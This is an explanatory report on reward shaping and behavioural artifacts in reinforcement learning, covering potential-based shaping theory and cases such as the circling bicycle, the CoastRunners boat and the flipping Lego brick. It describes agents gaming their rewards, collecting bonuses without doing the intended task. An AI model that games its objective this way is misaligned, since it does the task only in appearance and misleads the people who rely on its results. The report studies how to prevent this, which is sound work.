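# Behavioural artifacts in reward-maximising agents and the role of shaped rewards

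## How reward training works and what a behavioural artifact is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, to build programs that play board and video games, and to fine-tune language models. The resulting programs often earn high scores in ways nobody wanted. A simulated body rewarded for running may hop, flail its arms or skip sideways, and some game-playing programs circle to collect bonus points and never finish the course. Researchers disagree about what causes this behaviour, and in particular about how much of it is due to shaping rewards, the extra rewards that designers add to help the program learn.

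### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called its environment. At each time step, the agent observes some or all of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is always a single number. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) count even a robot's motors, joints and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. The agent in a simulated walker is therefore only the part that issues commands to the joints. In the Farama Foundation's Humanoid benchmark, for example, the agent receives 348 numbers describing the body and outputs 17 torques (turning forces at the joints).

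The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. In current work it is usually a neural network, and it usually gives probabilities: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for a policy that earns a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i}$$

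Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The return depends on chance in the environment and on the policy's random choices, so the goal is to maximise the expected return J(π) = E[G₀], the average return when the agent follows π from the start.

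When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards get nearly full weight. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, gives an intuitive reason for discounting (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one (an endless sum of rewards may not converge). With discounting, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The choice of γ also affects behaviour. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no sign of improving. It earns the same return whether it escapes directly or wanders for an hour first, so it gains nothing by escaping faster.

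Many of the walkers and runners in this literature learned by a policy-gradient method. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent open textbook, starts with the simplest of these, REINFORCE. The current policy plays out an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, while the program records every state, action and reward. The program then works out the return that followed each action and adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, in the direction

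$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\, G_t\right]$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change in the parameters that would make the recorded action more likely in that state, and the return scales the size of that change. Repeated over many thousands of episodes, these updates make actions that preceded high returns more common. The method works on almost any simulator because the formula needs only samples of what happened, not equations for the environment's physics.

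Reward training also assigns credit crudely. Bista gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions before reaching a goal. The simplest version of REINFORCE gives all ten equal credit, including any that were useless and perhaps one that did harm and that later actions made up for. The program can improve on this by crediting an action only with the rewards that came after it, and by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the return to expect from that state. The result is called the advantage, and the update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In another of Bista's examples, a drone that provides network coverage earns 4.0 by staying over its current users, in a state where the baseline is 4.2. The update makes staying less likely, even though the reward was positive. So small differences in return matter a good deal, and how an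 action looks to a human observer matters only if some part of the reward measures it.

### Why designers add rewards

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and a method that strengthens actions followed by reward has nothing to strengthen until some reward arrives. If a goal lies twenty moves away, each step offers four moves, and only one sequence gets there, random choices will find it about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰). Rewards this rare are called "sparse". Sutton and Barto trace the difficulty to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 called the resulting aimless wandering the "plateau problem".

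The obvious remedy is to pay for progress as well as for arrival. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes reward shaping, the addition of rewards based on the designer's knowledge of the task, as the most straightforward way to tackle sparsity, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that deep reinforcement learning has adopted it for this purpose. (The word comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on training animals. Sutton and Barto keep it for something closer to Skinner's practice, in which the trainer changes the reward or the task in stages as the learner improves. Most of the recent literature means simply an extra reward.)

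Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but many hand-written bonuses do not have that form. Sutton and Barto would rather leave the reward alone and put the designer's hunches into the program's starting estimates of how good each state is.

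Designers also add rewards to influence how the agent moves. The textbook generally advises that a reward should convey to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Yet a few pages earlier, its example of a robot arm that picks up and places objects includes a small penalty at every time step for jerky motion, which concerns how the arm moves. The penalty is reasonable, because an arm that damages itself by shaking is not useful even if it places every object correctly, and a count of placed objects will not reveal the shaking until something breaks.

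The word "reward" has four uses in this report. The task reward measures the task itself, such as forward speed or reaching a goal. A shaping reward is any reward added to guide learning or influence how the agent behaves. The proxy reward is the total that training actually maximises, usually the task reward plus shaping rewards. It stands in for the true reward, a hypothetical reward that would fully capture the designer's intention. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that maximising the expected sum of a single number can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. If they are right, a true reward exists for the walker, though its designer may not be able to write it down.

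In practice, designers approach the true reward indirectly, through what Sutton and Barto describe as an informal search in which they train an agent, look at the result, adjust the reward and try again. When they judge that a result looks wrong, they use criteria that the reward does not yet contain. A gap between the proxy and the true reward is not always a mistake, though. Experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009, reported in Sutton and Barto's textbook, showed that an agent with limited time, information or computing power sometimes comes closer to the designer's goal when it pursues a different one. The textbook compares this to taste. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain flavours, which serves them well enough until the food supply changes.

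### An invented walker

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. At each time step, a simulated two-legged walker receives a reward equal to its forward speed, plus 1 for staying up, minus a penalty for the effort its joints expend. The walker can behave in three ways.

| Behaviour | Speed | Staying up | Effort | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright gait | 1.50 | +1 | −0.20 | 2.30 |
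| Flailing gait | 1.60 | +1 | −0.25 | 2.35 |
| Standing still | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The flailing gait earns 0.05 more reward per step than upright walking. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no falls, its return is 235, compared with 230 for upright walking. A person watching would notice the flailing arms but hardly notice the extra speed. The training method uses only the returns. With a baseline between the two, flailing scores above it and upright walking below it, so repeated updates shift probability towards flailing. Flailing can earn a higher return even if it is less stable. A flailing walker that falls after 384 steps and earns nothing more still collects slightly more than an upright walker that never falls.

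A designer who sees this will probably increase the effort penalty. Doubling it produces a tie at 2.10, and tripling it puts the upright gait ahead, 1.90 to 1.85. But at eight times the original penalty, the upright gait earns only 0.90, and standing still earns the most of the three behaviours.

The reward for staying up does not affect the choice between walking and flailing when both gaits stay up, because both receive it equally. It matters a great deal early in training, however, because standing still forever is worth 100, while an agent that walks at the upright gait's rate but falls within 56 steps earns less. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns that a bonus given at every step can favour prolonging the episode over doing the task.

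Real rewards for walking look much like the invented one. The Farama Foundation describes the goal of its Humanoid benchmark as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, and doesn't mention posture or arms. Its *mo humanoid* version separates the reward into forward speed and the control cost of the action, and weighting these by 1.25 and 0.1 recovers the original. For a simpler walker that moves only in a vertical plane, *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) used a reward based on the gap between the walker's speed and a target of 5 metres per second, minus a small control cost. The episode ended early if the torso dropped too low.

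### Behavioural artifacts and the question of fault

A behavioural artifact is a feature of trained behaviour that the designer did not want and that comes from the reward, the simulator or the learning process. The flailing arms are an example. The definition depends on what the designer wanted, so the same hop could be an artifact to an animator and a good result to an engineer who cares only about speed. An unexpected solution that the designer is glad to have is not an artifact. The term is broader than "specification gaming", in which an agent satisfies its objective as written but not as intended, because an artifact may also come from a training run that went badly.

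Finding the cause of an artifact is harder than spotting one. In the invented example, the two added terms did not cause the flailing. If both are removed and only speed is rewarded, flailing beats the upright gait by 0.10 instead of 0.05. Now suppose that the unwanted gait is a low shuffle with a speed of 1.45 and an effort charge of 0.10. It also earns 2.35 per step. If the added terms are removed, the upright gait wins, 1.50 to 1.45, so the effort charge caused this artifact. Both unwanted gaits have the same total score, so a designer who looked only at the total could not tell the two cases apart.

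The fault may also lie outside the terms present in the reward. The reward might lack a term for posture, or the floor might be so flat and empty that flailing arms never hit anything. The optimiser might also have settled on a poor gait when a better one, by the same reward, was available. A table of three behaviours makes this easy to check, but nobody has such a table for a body with 17 joint torques. The learning set-up clearly mattered when Merel and colleagues trained a humanoid to run forward from random starting poses and got an "extremely unnatural sideways skip". When they drew the starting poses from recordings of people, the gait became more natural, though still awkward.

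Researchers have proposed four main explanations for behavioural artifacts, which overlap. The first is that shaping rewards change which behaviour earns the most, so the agent learns to do something other than the task. The second is that the reward barely depends on how the agent moves, so very different gaits score about the same and which one it learns is a matter of chance. The third is that designers hand-tune rewards to get what a varied environment would supply, since rough and changing ground eliminates fragile gaits without any extra reward term. The most general is that every reward designers can write is imperfect, and that optimising any imperfect reward hard enough produces behaviour its designer did not intend.

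## The view that shaping rewards change what the best behaviour is

The oldest of these explanations puts the blame on the rewards that designers add. On this view, nothing went wrong in the learning.

The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that is still learning to balance will almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress. In their first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away from it. It "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The bicycle heads towards a distant goal for about half of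 each lap, so the agent collected reward on that half and lost none on the other. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves identified their reward function as the cause of the circling.

Later accounts tend to describe the agent's circles as smaller than they were. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes them as small. The original loops were 40 to 100 metres across and centred on the start, so the agent was not hovering near the goal. The same paper repeats another early case, in which a soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

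### How a small bonus can outweigh the goal

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, five cells from a goal. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. To help the agent along, the designer pays 0.1 for every step nearer and, like Randløv and Alstrøm, charges nothing for a step back. Going straight to the goal returns

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4) + 0.99^4 \approx 0.49 + 0.96 = 1.45$$

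An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects the bonus on every other step:

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

The loop is worth more than three times as much as the goal. (An agent that maximised this reward exactly would first walk to the cell beside the goal and do its pacing there, for 5.17.)

Even a small bonus can make pacing the better policy. At 0.022 per step, about a fiftieth of the goal reward, pacing still returns 1.11, compared with 1.07 for going straight. The result also depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and the original bonus of 0.1, going straight returns 1.07 and pacing only 0.53. Designers raise γ to give distant goals more weight, but this also increases the value of an endless series of small bonuses.

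More training would not stop this agent from looping, and a better learning algorithm would only find the loop sooner. The strongest point in favour of the view is that it explains strange behaviour in an agent that has learned its task perfectly. The view can also be tested, because the strange behaviour should no longer be the best behaviour if the designer rewards progress in a way that cannot create loops.

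### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards have this property. The designer attaches a score Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the discounted change in the score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With an added reward of this form, the best policies are exactly the ones that were best without it. The proof takes a few lines. Say the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping reward for the step from s_t to s_{t+1} counts with weight γᵗ in the return, so the first T steps contribute

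$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds a term γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s_{t+1}) that the next step subtracts, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The shaped return from s₀ is therefore the original return minus Φ(s₀) for every policy π, so shaping does not change the order of the policies.

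Klassen points out that because this holds for every policy, not only the best ones, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. This matters in practice because no one trains a walker to the exact optimum.

If Φ in the corridor is −0.1 times the distance to the goal, the first step forward gives a reward of 0.104, and stepping back again gives a reward of −0.095.

| Reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth for ever |
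|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.96 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 0.1 per step nearer | 1.45 | 5.03 |
| Goal, plus change in potential | 1.46 | 0.50 |

The straight route leads by 0.96 in the last row, as it does in the first. Pacing eventually earns 0.50 in shaping reward, but so do the straight route and standing still at the start, which earns 0.005 per step. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the guarantee as "no cycle" yielding a net benefit, yet one step forward and one back still earn about 0.01 after discounting. Bahrpeyma (2026), in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states this more carefully, saying that the steps of a cycle may well carry shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

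Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, the only safe changes to the reward are potential-based shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. Roughly, any other bonus gives different totals for some pair of routes between the same states, and that difference determines which route is best in a task where the two are otherwise nearly equal. As Bahrpeyma notes, this means that no other form is safe for every possible task, not that all useful shaping must be potential-based, as readers sometimes assume. A carelessly chosen bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, as 0.01 per step nearer is in the corridor.

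The proof assumes that the episode runs for ever, but most episodes end. If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over, and the agent can influence it by choosing where, or whether, to finish. The remedy, which Forbes and colleagues date to 2017, is to count the potential as zero at the end of the episode. Without this step, shaping can again change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor's designer lowers every potential by 2, including the goal's. The differences between cells hardly change, but arriving at the goal now involves a final potential of −2. Going straight returns 1.56 and pacing for ever returns 2.50, so the best policy is once again never to arrive. If the designer resets the goal's potential to zero, the straight route regains its lead of 0.96.

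Wiewiora showed what this kind of shaping amounts to. Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the program corrects the entry by a fraction of the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where r is the reward just received. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to r. But one can equally well attach the Φ(s′) to the next state's Q-values and the Φ(s) to the present one, and the result is the ordinary, unshaped error for a table in which every entry is higher by the potential of its state. So a learner with shaping, and a learner without it whose table simply starts out higher by Φ, make identical corrections for ever. They also act identically, as long as they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) raises all of a state's actions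 equally.

In the corridor, the shaping is equivalent to an initial guess that a cell five steps away is worth −0.5 and a cell next to the goal −0.1. Experience gradually overwrites the guess, so a bad potential can slow learning without changing what the agent should eventually learn. For a table, this is the same method as Sutton and Barto's advice to put the designer's hunches into the starting estimates. The proof covers tables and does not automatically carry over to neural networks. Shaping can also be safe without being useful. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that whether even an ideal potential helps depends on the initial Q-values.

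### The boat and the brick

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures to bonuses that were not potential-based. Two later cases, now at least as famous, fit this analysis to different degrees.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI adds that completing the course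 normally could not have earned as much.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The incentives match those in the corridor, since the agent is rewarded for hitting a target, as it was for stepping forward, and there is no penalty when the target reappears, as there was none for stepping back. A potential-based version would reward the agent for the number of targets currently down and subtract that reward when a target reappeared, so a lap of the lagoon would gain nothing.

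But OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing, and the score was the whole reward. Taken strictly, the theorem would protect the best policy under that score, and circling scores higher than finishing. The boat is a shaping failure only if one treats the unwritten goal of finishing as the task reward and the written score as an addition to it. That is a reasonable description of the game's design, since the targets lead human players round the course, but it describes OpenAI's mistake less well. OpenAI's mistake was to take the score as a measure of racing.

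The Lego-stacking arm is a cleaner case because its designers wrote down a task reward first. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. When the only reward was 1 for stacked bricks, the arm learned nothing. So they added 0.125 for having the fingers in a box-shaped region around the first brick, and 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they assumed required the arm to be holding it. The version that worked also had terms that grew smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached its target position. The agent collects these rewards at every step it spends in the relevant state.

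They report three failures along the way. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it flipped the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The paper's reward for grasping was a flat 0.25 once the brick was above a threshold height, though some retellings suggest that it rose with the height of the brick's underside.

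If the 0.25 had been a potential, even with the wrong reference point, flipping the brick would have earned about 0.25 once. Leaving it flipped would have earned nothing more, and the agent would have lost that credit at the end of the episode, when the potential counts as zero. The mistake would still have sent early learning in the wrong direction, but flipping could not have outranked stacking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* stresses that the theorem's guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct.

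In the remaining failure, the arm held the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. This failure fits the view less well. With 50 steps left, holding the brick earns 12.5 before discounting, while giving up the grasping reward for 10 steps and then collecting 1 per step for the other 40 earns 40. An arm that could stack reliably would earn more by stacking, so the added reward had probably not changed the best behaviour. It had created a temporary loss of reward between grasping and stacking, and the arm had not learned to get past it.

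Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping rewards. They started training episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm sometimes began with most of the task complete. With a reward only for stacking, and so no bonus that could distort the behaviour, every run learned the full task within a million steps, less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. This method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator before training starts.

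Where neither exists, designers still depend on bonuses, and they increasingly ask language models to write them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, one of the two most common faults in such rewards was "reward flooding", in which an agent can collect bonuses without completing the task. On one grid puzzle, agents succeeded 64 per cent of the time with no shaping and 38 per cent with the model's first attempt, though results varied widely between runs. Shaping can still be necessary, however. On a harder puzzle, agents succeeded 2 per cent of the time without shaping and 98 per cent after the model had revised its rewards using training results.

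### Attempts to make any bonus safe

Advice is awkward to express as a potential. A designer may know that the agent should usually turn right, or that it should visit unfamiliar rooms, but have no score over states whose changes would express this. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to convert an arbitrary bonus into one that doesn't change the best behaviour, though several of their methods later needed correction.

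They had two extensions of the theorem to build on. One lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state, provided that the program adds the potential back when it chooses what to do. The other, by Devlin and Kudenko in 2012, lets the potential change during training, with the reward for each step equal to γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s). In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues combined them in a clever construction. Their program treats the negative of the advice as a reward in its own right and learns its long-run value, nudging Φ(s, a) towards

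$$-R^{\text{advice}}(s, a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s', a')$$

Once Φ converges, rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R^advice(s, a), so the potential-based reward equals the advice, whatever the advice is. Because Φ started at zero, the leftover term in the telescoping sum also seemed to be zero, so the program apparently did not need to add anything back.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. For an agent deciding what to do at time t, the sum begins at time t, so the leftover term is the current potential Φ_t(s, a), not the initial one. This term depends on the action, so it can change which action is best. They tested this on a two-by-two grid with bad advice that gave +1 for moves away from the goal. An ordinary learner found the shortest path, but the advised learner never settled on it, even with extra random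 exploration. The 2015 experiments had used only good advice, which hid the problem.

The correction is to add the current potential back when choosing actions. This restored the guarantee, but even with good advice the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. When the advice is always positive, the potential Φ becomes more negative during training, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping added.

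This problem arises with any procedure that turns advice into potentials. Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to every policy from a given start, so it cannot lastingly favour any behaviour, which is what advice is meant to do. The procedure must eventually take back any reward it adds. Behboudian and colleagues instead propose leaving the reward unchanged and biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, then reducing that bias to zero over the course of training. This worked on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, although the guarantee applies only once the bias has reached zero.

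Forbes and colleagues (2024) worked on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching states that are new to it. Their methods give the bonus during the episode and deduct it again, either in one sum at the end or after a fixed delay. In small grid worlds, these methods kept agents from settling on bad policies and sometimes sped up training. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported results from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents hardly score without an exploration bonus. Every existing method designed to leave the best behaviour unchanged did worse there than the plain bonus, which can change it.

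Agents that had the bonus deducted at the end of the episode never scored a point, because of discounting. A deduction N steps after a bonus must be 1/γᴺ times as large to cancel it, which is about 23,000 times as large when γ is 0.99 and the delay is 1,000 steps. This final penalty outweighed everything else. Shorter delays did better, but even the best, a single step, did worse than the bonus with no deduction. Behboudian and colleagues' fading method did well at first, then worse as the bonus approached zero.

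The 2025 paper's own method does not use the potential-based form. It uses the program's running estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and changes the bonus only where it would otherwise make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. A version that phases in this correction beat the plain bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038, a modest result given that the team tried three versions). The proof assumes that the value estimates are good and that training will settle only on policies that no small change would clearly improve. The team phased in the correction because value estimates are worst early in training, when an agent most needs guidance.

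Bahrpeyma's review adds two warnings about potentials that change during training. First, if the potential depends on the learner's changing estimates, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem whose states include those estimates, and does not necessarily hold for the original task. Second, many programs store past experience and reuse it. If such a program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the potential terms no longer cancel.

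*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* avoids the conversion problem by using a vision-language model, which can judge images, to train the potential itself and keep improving it throughout training. If the program meets Bahrpeyma's conditions, bad judgements from the model slow the agent's learning but don't change the best policy. This looks like the most promising direction for tasks with a clear goal, since a judgement of how close a state is to the goal is already almost a potential.

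### When the original reward is the problem

All of this work preserves the best policy under the original reward, which may not be the policy the designer wants. Under the invented walker's reward, flailing returned 235 and upright walking 230. If the designer adds a potential that is high whenever the arms hang still, both returns shift by the same amount, because both gaits start from the same state. Flailing keeps its lead of 5, however large the potential is. A designer who wants the upright gait needs a bonus that changes which policy is best, and potential-based shaping cannot do that.

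The reward for staying up shows the same limit. In a task that never ended, +1 per step would be potential-based, because with γ = 0.99 and Φ = −100 everywhere, γΦ − Φ is 1. But a fall ends the episode, and the final potential must be zero, so the potential-based version would have to give the walker a reward of 100 when it fell. The discounted total would then be 100 whether it fell or not, and the reward would give it no reason to stay on its feet. Designers add staying-up rewards and effort penalties to change the best behaviour, so policy invariance would defeat their purpose.

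The view is therefore strongest when the task reward is sound and the bonus was meant only as guidance, as with the bicycle and the flipped brick. Rewriting the bonus as a change in potential then corrects any distortion it introduced, and checking whether the odd behaviour still earns the most shows whether the bonus was to blame. For most simulated walkers, the odd behaviour may still earn the most, because their task reward is forward speed. If a body runs fastest with its arms flailing, then flailing was the best policy before anyone added a bonus.

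## The view that the reward says too little about how to move

Many designers reward a target speed instead of top speed, so a faster gait has no advantage. Suppose the invented walker gets the highest reward at a speed of exactly 1.50, with no penalty for effort. A flailing gait slowed to 1.50 then scores the same as the upright one, so the reward does not push training towards either. Researchers call such a reward under-specified, meaning that very different behaviours score about equally because the reward does not depend on how they differ.

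To put this more exactly, let J* be the highest expected return that any policy can reach, and take all the policies that come within a small margin ε of it:

$$\Pi_\varepsilon = \{\pi : J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\}$$

The reward is under-specified if the designer would judge some high-reward policies very differently from others. Successful training produces one of these policies, but the reward has little influence on which one.

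A walking body can satisfy a velocity reward in very many ways. A typical velocity reward depends on three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn), whereas the humanoid that Merel and colleagues trained had 56 joint movements to control at every step. Most ways of coordinating them end in a fall, but many carry the body forward at the right speed, and only a small fraction of those look human. Training also starts from random twitching, so a gait of small, fast twitches is probably easier to find than a stride. However, nobody has counted the possible gaits, and the argument does not predict which one a given run will produce.

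Merel and colleagues described the problem early, in 2017, writing that simple rewards tend to produce "overly stereotyped" movement that does not look human. Their humanoid's sideways skip supports the argument well, because changing the starting poses removed it under the same reward, an effect they describe as reliable. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (Yu, Turk and Liu, 2018) reports a similar case, in which a simulated four-legged animal with a target speed of 7 metres per second learned to trot in some runs and gallop in others. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters.

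### Low energy and symmetry as a remedy

Yu and colleagues saw that the simulated walkers of the time used far more energy than animals do, and that they moved lopsidedly even when their left and right sides were identical. To correct these faults, they favoured low effort and symmetry, two general principles from biomechanics that apply equally to bodies with two, four or six legs and require no recordings of real movement.

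Most rewards already included an effort penalty, but designers feared that a large one would stop the agent from learning to walk at all, so they kept it too small to affect the gait much. Yu and colleagues made the penalty larger and temporarily helped the learner with a simulated spring at the pelvis, which steadied it from side to side and pushed it towards the target speed. The help weakened every few seconds within an episode, and the program reduced it further once the learner could stay up for six seconds and earn 70 per cent of the return it had earned with full help. The program checked the return as well as the time because a learner can stay up for six seconds by standing still. Without the spring, the same reward usually produced characters that stood still or fell over slowly.

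Symmetry is harder to reward, because it shows only over a whole stride and an untrained policy has no strides. Yu and colleagues instead compared what the policy does in a state with what it does in the mirror image of that state:

$$L_{\text{sym}}(\theta) = \sum_i \big\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - \Psi_a\big(\pi_\theta(\Psi_o(s_i))\big) \big\rVert^2$$

Here π_θ(s) is the policy's average action in state s, Ψ_o swaps left and right in the state, and Ψ_a swaps them in the action. The sum is zero if the policy treats the left leg in one pose exactly as it treats the right leg in the mirrored pose. Training minimises this sum alongside the usual objective, as a soft constraint on the policy rather than as part of the reward. The sum could not simply be added to the reward, because the policy-gradient formula assumes that the parameters affect which episodes occur but not the reward a given episode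 earns.

In a walking test on a simplified two-legged body, average effort was 2.01 with both remedies and 2.98 without the symmetry term. Ordinary training with a light effort penalty also taught the body to walk, but the motion was jerky and effort averaged 5.96. When the same body ran, the symmetry term cut an index of left-right difference from 0.498 to 0.003. The term still allows asymmetrical motion. A humanoid carrying 10 kilograms in its right hand learned a suitably lopsided walk, because the mirror image of that state has the weight in the left hand.

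These principles reduce the number of high-scoring gaits, but many remain. Yu and colleagues concede that their characters moved less well than those trained on recordings of people or animals. When they greatly increased the strength of the humanoid's legs, it hopped. A two-footed hop is perfectly symmetrical, so the symmetry term doesn't penalise it. Even the help given in training could produce an artifact. In an earlier version, two walls kept the character from falling sideways, and it learned to lean on one of them. As the program moved the walls apart, the character leaned further until it fell.

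### A robot dog with and without a style reward

The clearest experiment on under-specification comes from Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They trained a simulated version of the A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, to follow speed commands. The task reward at each step was

$$r^g = w^v \exp\big(-\lVert \hat v - v \rVert\big) + w^\omega \exp\big(-\lvert \hat\omega - \omega \rvert\big)$$

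where v̂ is the commanded forward and sideways velocity, ω̂ is the commanded rate of turn, and v and ω are what the robot actually does. Each exponential equals 1 when the robot matches the command and shrinks as the error grows. Neither term refers to the legs, though tracking velocity does tend to favour gaits such as the trot, which keep the body's speed steady.

The team compared three policies. The first was trained with only the task reward. The second was trained with the task reward and 13 hand-written style terms from earlier work by Rudin and colleagues. The third was trained with the task reward and a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place.

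The learned reward comes from a second neural network, the discriminator. The team first converted the dog's recorded movements into joint angles and velocities for the robot's body. During training, the discriminator receives pairs of successive states (s, s′), some from the dog and some from the robot, and learns to output +1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. The robot's style reward is then

$$r^s = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big]$$

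where D is the discriminator's output. A movement that the discriminator takes for the dog's earns 1, one that leaves it undecided (D = 0) earns 0.75, and one that it confidently attributes to the robot earns nothing. The total reward is 0.35 times the task reward plus 0.65 times the style reward. Both networks keep training, so as the robot's movements improve, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. This opposition is why the method, which came from computer animation, has the name adversarial motion priors. Because the discriminator sees only two moments at a time, the robot need not replay any recorded clip, and it can move at speeds the dog never used.

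The table gives average speeds and costs of transport in simulation. The cost of transport is the motors' mechanical power output divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, so a lower figure means the robot uses less energy per unit of weight and distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Speed, 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
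| Speed, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, 13 hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, learned style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

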